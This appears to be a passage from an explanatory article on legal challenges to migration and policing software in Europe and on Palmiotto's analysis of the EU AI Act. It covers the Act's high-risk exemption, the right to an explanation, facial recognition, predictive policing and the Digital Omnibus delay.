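In May 2024 they interviewed people involved in four of the five challenges. They spoke to staff at Privacy International about both UK practices and to the journalist and computer scientist Anna Biselli about phone data in Germany. They also interviewed the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula about the Greek camp systems, which she had helped the organisation Homo Digitalis contest.

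Organisations led the challenges because migrants rarely could do so themselves. Asylum seekers often feared the authorities deciding their cases. In the Greek camps, people were effectively detained and faced deportation if their claims failed, which made it hard to find anyone willing to sue.

The main obstacle was getting information. Privacy International helped tagged migrants request their own location data, then went through one migrant's data with them point by point and found errors. Requests for personal data do not reveal how a system works, so organisations also sought data protection impact assessments, in which authorities describe a system's risks. The BAMF refused to give Biselli its assessments, and she and her partners missed the deadline to challenge the refusal. The Home Office could take more than a year to resolve a request.

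Organisations also needed technical expertise. Privacy International's technologists bought ankle tags and tested them for months. Others worked with outside specialists, as the German civil rights organisation GFF did with Biselli.

Authorities also avoided a ruling on whether their decisions were automated. The Home Office had a tool that recommended whether someone should keep wearing an electronic tag, but denied using it in the cases that reached court. In other cases, it removed the tag as soon as the person sued. Privacy International said that the right not to be subject to automated decisions had so far achieved nothing in its tagging cases.

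The organisations still won on other grounds. The Greek data protection authority took more than two years to fine the migration ministry €175,000 over the camp systems, partly for incomplete impact assessments. In March 2024 the UK's regulator issued an enforcement notice and a warning to the Home Office over GPS tagging. The High Court in London had already ruled that the British policy of seizing and searching migrants' phones was unlawful.

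In Germany, a 2017 law allowed the BAMF to analyse the phones of asylum seekers without identity documents. GFF supported three claimants in different cities, and one case reached the Federal Administrative Court. On 16 February 2023, the court ruled that the BAMF could not routinely analyse phones at registration without first considering the other information and documents available. In *Contesting automation*, Palmiotto and Ozkul (2024) note that the court allowed the practice to continue under strict conditions. They also cite government figures for 2022 showing that 67.6% of the phone reports contained no usable findings.

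Palmiotto and Ozkul recommend that authorities publish impact assessments and that governments give data protection regulators more resources. Their account of the obstacles is detailed, but it rests on five cases in which someone had already brought a challenge, so it cannot show how many organisations gave up earlier. A related article, *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights*, finds that civil society groups have also gone to court where regulators fail to enforce the GDPR against large internet companies.

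AFAR built the Tech Litigation Database to make earlier cases easier to find. According to IE University, Palmiotto still edits it. The database collects decisions by courts and data protection authorities worldwide on the use of new technologies in the public sector. Each entry has an English summary, and users can search by country, sector, technology, the rights affected and the legal requirements that emerged. The latest published count available is from February 2024, shortly before the launch, when the database held 50 cases, 15 of them on migration. For comparison, Tech Policy Press' *Beyond regulation* describes a dataset of 500 AI cases, only 49 of which concern the use of AI by public administrations.

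### Would a broader Article 22 be enough?

The SCHUFA judgment could make Palmiotto's taxonomy less necessary. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the judgment confirms that assigning a score can itself amount to a decision. If so, a dialect report or a red flag on a marriage might be a decision too. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit scoring to AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

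A broader reading of Article 22 would let many people ask for an explanation and for a person to reconsider the result. It would not cover a triage tool that has no significant effect on the applicant, or a report that is only one influence among several. Governments can also authorise automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards. Article 22 does not determine whether a suspicion is reasonable or evidence is reliable. Palmiotto's approach would still be needed for those questions, although fewer people would depend on it.

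Her categories should apply well to criminal justice, where suspicion and evidence are established legal concepts. Fair Trials' *Litigation as a tool to protect fair trial rights* describes a New Jersey ruling that a defendant needed access to a facial recognition system's source code and error rates. The ruling fits her account of automated evidence.

Palmiotto's taxonomy is harder to apply to welfare. The Dutch system that wrongly cast suspicion on families claiming childcare benefits fits it, but software may also calculate how much someone is owed or must repay. *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025), a study of public interest litigation, discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Such a calculation could serve as evidence of a debt or, if nobody checks it, amount to a solely automated decision. Palmiotto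 expected gaps of this kind and invited specialists in other fields to add categories.

Other scholars have classified automation differently. *A Taxonomy of Automated Decision-Making* (Bacher, 2023) focuses on private organisations and starts with the structure of the decision and the relationship between the parties. Hofmann and Pflücke's (2024) book on EU law is closer to Palmiotto's approach because it considers the phases of decision-making and the procedural rights that apply. It is unclear how far judges and scholars have adopted or disputed her three categories. The passenger-data and phone-data rulings support her reasoning, but they came before her article and so are not evidence that courts have accepted her taxonomy.

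## Her assessment of the AI Act, facial recognition and predictive policing

While Palmiotto was studying migration software in Berlin, the EU was negotiating the AI Act, including how strictly to regulate such software. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Palmiotto (2025) reconstructs those negotiations to find out why the protection of fundamental rights became stronger in some parts of the text and weaker in others.

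She uses process tracing, which follows the steps leading to an outcome and looks for the cause of each. She compares the European Commission, which proposed the law in April 2021; the Council, which represents national governments; and the European Parliament. They settled the final text in trilogues, private negotiations that ended in December 2023. According to *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, the Hertie School's announcement of a talk by Palmiotto on this research, the Act began as a law about products in the internal market and moved towards protecting rights as the GDPR does.

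In a June 2024 version of the article, Palmiotto (2024) concludes that the trilogues were the pivotal stage. Parliament generally succeeded in adding safeguards, but the Council had the most influence over law enforcement, migration and national security. She attributes the Council's influence to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters they regard as central to the state.

The successive drafts support her account of who prevailed. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's proposal did not ban emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, facial recognition databases or predictions that an individual will commit a crime. The final Act restricts all four. Parliament also secured a duty on public authorities to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them.

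The gains were smaller in policing and border control. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools. The Act excludes systems used solely for national security. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and asylum go into a section closed to the public. That secrecy will hinder organisations that bring strategic litigation for migrants.

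The drafts are weaker evidence of motive. Governments may have wanted to protect their authority, as Palmiotto argues, or to keep tools their police considered useful.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as examining asylum applications. The Commission's proposal classified every system on the list as high-risk. The Council's position of December 2022 exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk.

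Parliament proposed a different test in June 2023. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system fell below that threshold would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object.

The final version, Article 6(3), exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions:

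- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. For other systems, the provider makes the initial judgement on whether the exemption applies. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request, but the final Act omits the three-month review that Parliament proposed.

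Providers have an interest in concluding that their systems are exempt, because exemption frees them from most of the Act's duties. They may also lack the information to judge correctly. Palmiotto's research on asylum decisions shows that the influence of software depends on how officials use its output. A company that sells a dialect-recognition program may regard the program's report as preparatory, while officials treat a mismatch as a reason to disbelieve the applicant. The company would have to predict this before officials started using the program.

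Rights organisations objected to the change during the negotiations. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* called it a "dangerous loophole". The argument for some exemption is that Annex III covers whole areas of activity, so a program that only converts asylum files into another format might otherwise carry the same duties as one that assesses credibility. Social Europe's *The AI Act* reports that the negotiators added the conditions to limit the duties to genuinely high-risk uses. Parliament's notification procedure would also have done this, and it would have given someone other than the provider a chance to check.

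### The right to an explanation

The Commission's proposal gave people affected by AI no right to an explanation. Parliament added one as Article 68c. According to CDT, a digital rights organisation, it covered decisions that were based on a high-risk system and affected someone's health, safety, fundamental rights or socio-economic well-being. Parliament also wanted to let people complain to a supervisory authority and challenge the authority's decision in court.

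The right to an explanation survived in a narrower form as Article 86. A person can ask the deployer, such as an asylum authority, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament's draft also covered the input data, which the final article does not mention. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right. The Act kept the right to complain but dropped the separate right to a judicial remedy.

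Article 86 still goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even when an official takes the decision. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a provider wrongly exempts its product under Article 6(3), the deployer can tell applicants that they have no right to an explanation. An applicant would first have to dispute the classification, probably without seeing the provider's reasons for it.

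### Facial recognition at a protest

In their 2023 case note, *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, Palmiotto and Menéndez González examined police use of AI in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case. In 2019, police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Nikolay Glukhin in the Moscow underground, holding a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Glukhin said the police used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots and collected footage from stations he had passed through. He said they used live facial recognition several days later to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

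Glukhin could not easily prove that police had used facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly. The Russian government did not deny it, and many reports described police identifying other protesters this way. This approach to proof could help others who suspect that software played a part in their case but cannot obtain the records.

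The judges unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of expression. They held that police use of facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that live use requires even stronger ones. Identifying and arresting a peaceful protester this way could discourage others from demonstrating, and it did not meet a "pressing social need".

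Palmiotto and Menéndez González emphasise the Court's conclusion that such intrusive technology is incompatible with the values of a democratic society governed by the rule of law. The judgment applies that conclusion to someone exercising the right to freedom of expression, not to every police use of facial recognition. Cocito (2024) notes this limit in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reading the judgment as a ruling against blanket use on protesters without detailed rules and safeguards. The Court did not decide whether live facial recognition is inherently incompatible with the Convention, or consider under Article 6 what a defendant would need to test a facial recognition match.

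The AI Act bars police in EU countries from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for certain victims or missing people, prevent serious threats such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Glukhin's offence would not qualify, so the Act would have prohibited the search that he said led to his arrest.

The Act would not have prohibited the earlier step, identifying Glukhin from recorded images, but it treats this use as high-risk. Police generally need approval to search for a suspect this way, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They don't need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to an offence. Police with a video of an unlawful demonstration might rely on this exception. The Strasbourg judgment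 may therefore be more useful than the Act to someone in Glukhin's position, because it requires police to justify the intrusion even when investigating an actual offence.

### Does the Act ban predictive policing?

In December 2024, Palmiotto addressed this question in an opinion piece for *EU Law Live*. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, prohibits systems that predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or an assessment of their personality traits.

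Parliament had proposed a wider ban that also covered predictions about groups and predictions based on location or past offences. In *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems*, Fair Trials criticised the negotiators for excluding systems that target areas rather than individuals. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the final ban also does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

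The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, help clarify which predictive policing systems the Act bans. Under the guidelines, police may not use software to score residents' risk of terrorism from their age, nationality, address and type of car. Software that ranks streets by the likelihood of burglary generally falls outside the ban because it assesses places rather than people. Police could also use software to help assess a person whom witnesses and fingerprints already connect to a burglary.

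The answer to the question in the heading is therefore "only in part". The guidelines do not bind the courts, which will have to decide how much additional evidence a prediction needs before the word "solely" no longer applies to it. A police force might add a minor fact to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applies, but the requirement that facts be objective, verifiable and directly linked to criminal activity should prevent the crudest attempts.

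Like Palmiotto's account of automated suspicion, the Act's ban reflects the principle that authorities need a reason specific to the person. The Act's preamble refers to "reasonable suspicion" when explaining the ban. Her principle is broader because it would also apply to systems the Act permits, so an officer could not stop someone merely because they lived on a street that software had ranked as high-risk.

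### Can duties on providers protect people later?

For high-risk systems, the Act relies heavily on duties that providers must fulfil before sale, such as managing risks, checking data and making human oversight possible. EU law regulates machinery and toys in a similar way. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that combining this tradition with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between them. They identify problems in the speed of technological change, the way regulators frame AI and institutions' tendency to keep to established paths.

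A manufacturer can test whether a toy contains parts that a child might swallow, and the result will hold for nearly every child. But in an asylum case, a program that identifies an applicant's dialect can pass an accuracy test and still contribute to an unfair refusal if the official misunderstands the report or the applicant has no chance to answer it. Parliament added rights to the Act, but much of its structure still comes from product law, which complicates the shift that Palmiotto describes.

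Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the result a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting rights and securing the expected benefits of AI. He notes that lawmakers gave up a broader approach that would have covered whether society finds a use of AI acceptable. His account of the choice of risk management as a political bargain fits Palmiotto's findings about the trilogues.

Others think the compromise already demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, told IESE Insight that he was not sure the Act had found the right balance for smaller companies. He thought lawmakers could have exempted some businesses from certain rules until they reached a given size. Such an exemption would reduce costs, but a provider's size is a poor guide to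 the harm its software can do, since a small company may supply the only language-analysis tool that a national asylum office uses.

The main question is whether duties that a provider fulfils before sale can protect someone whom a deployer later harms. Unlike individual rights, these duties can benefit people who never learn that software was involved or cannot afford a lawyer. They also produce technical documents and logs that may later serve as evidence. But a provider cannot foresee every use, and the affected person has no part in the provider's assessment. Palmiotto's research on litigation suggests that the documents will matter most if people can obtain them, but the Act gives individuals no general right to obtain them.

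### When the high-risk rules apply

None of these duties yet applies to the systems in Annex III. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that negotiations then broke down, so the original date might stand. The institutions agreed on 7 May 2026 and signed the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

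The current dates are as follows:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, including the partial ban on predictive policing | 2 February 2025 |
| New prohibition on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including those for policing, migration and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

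The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026.

Raposo considers the changes largely cosmetic because companies will face the same demands later. By contrast, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that lawmakers weakened safeguards before anyone could use them and encouraged companies to lobby for more changes.

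The delay also affects the right to an explanation for the people Palmiotto studies, because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification. Some may wait even longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless significant design changes triggered the duties sooner. An asylum applicant who wants to contest a dialect report today must therefore rely mainly on the Charter, asylum law and the GDPR.
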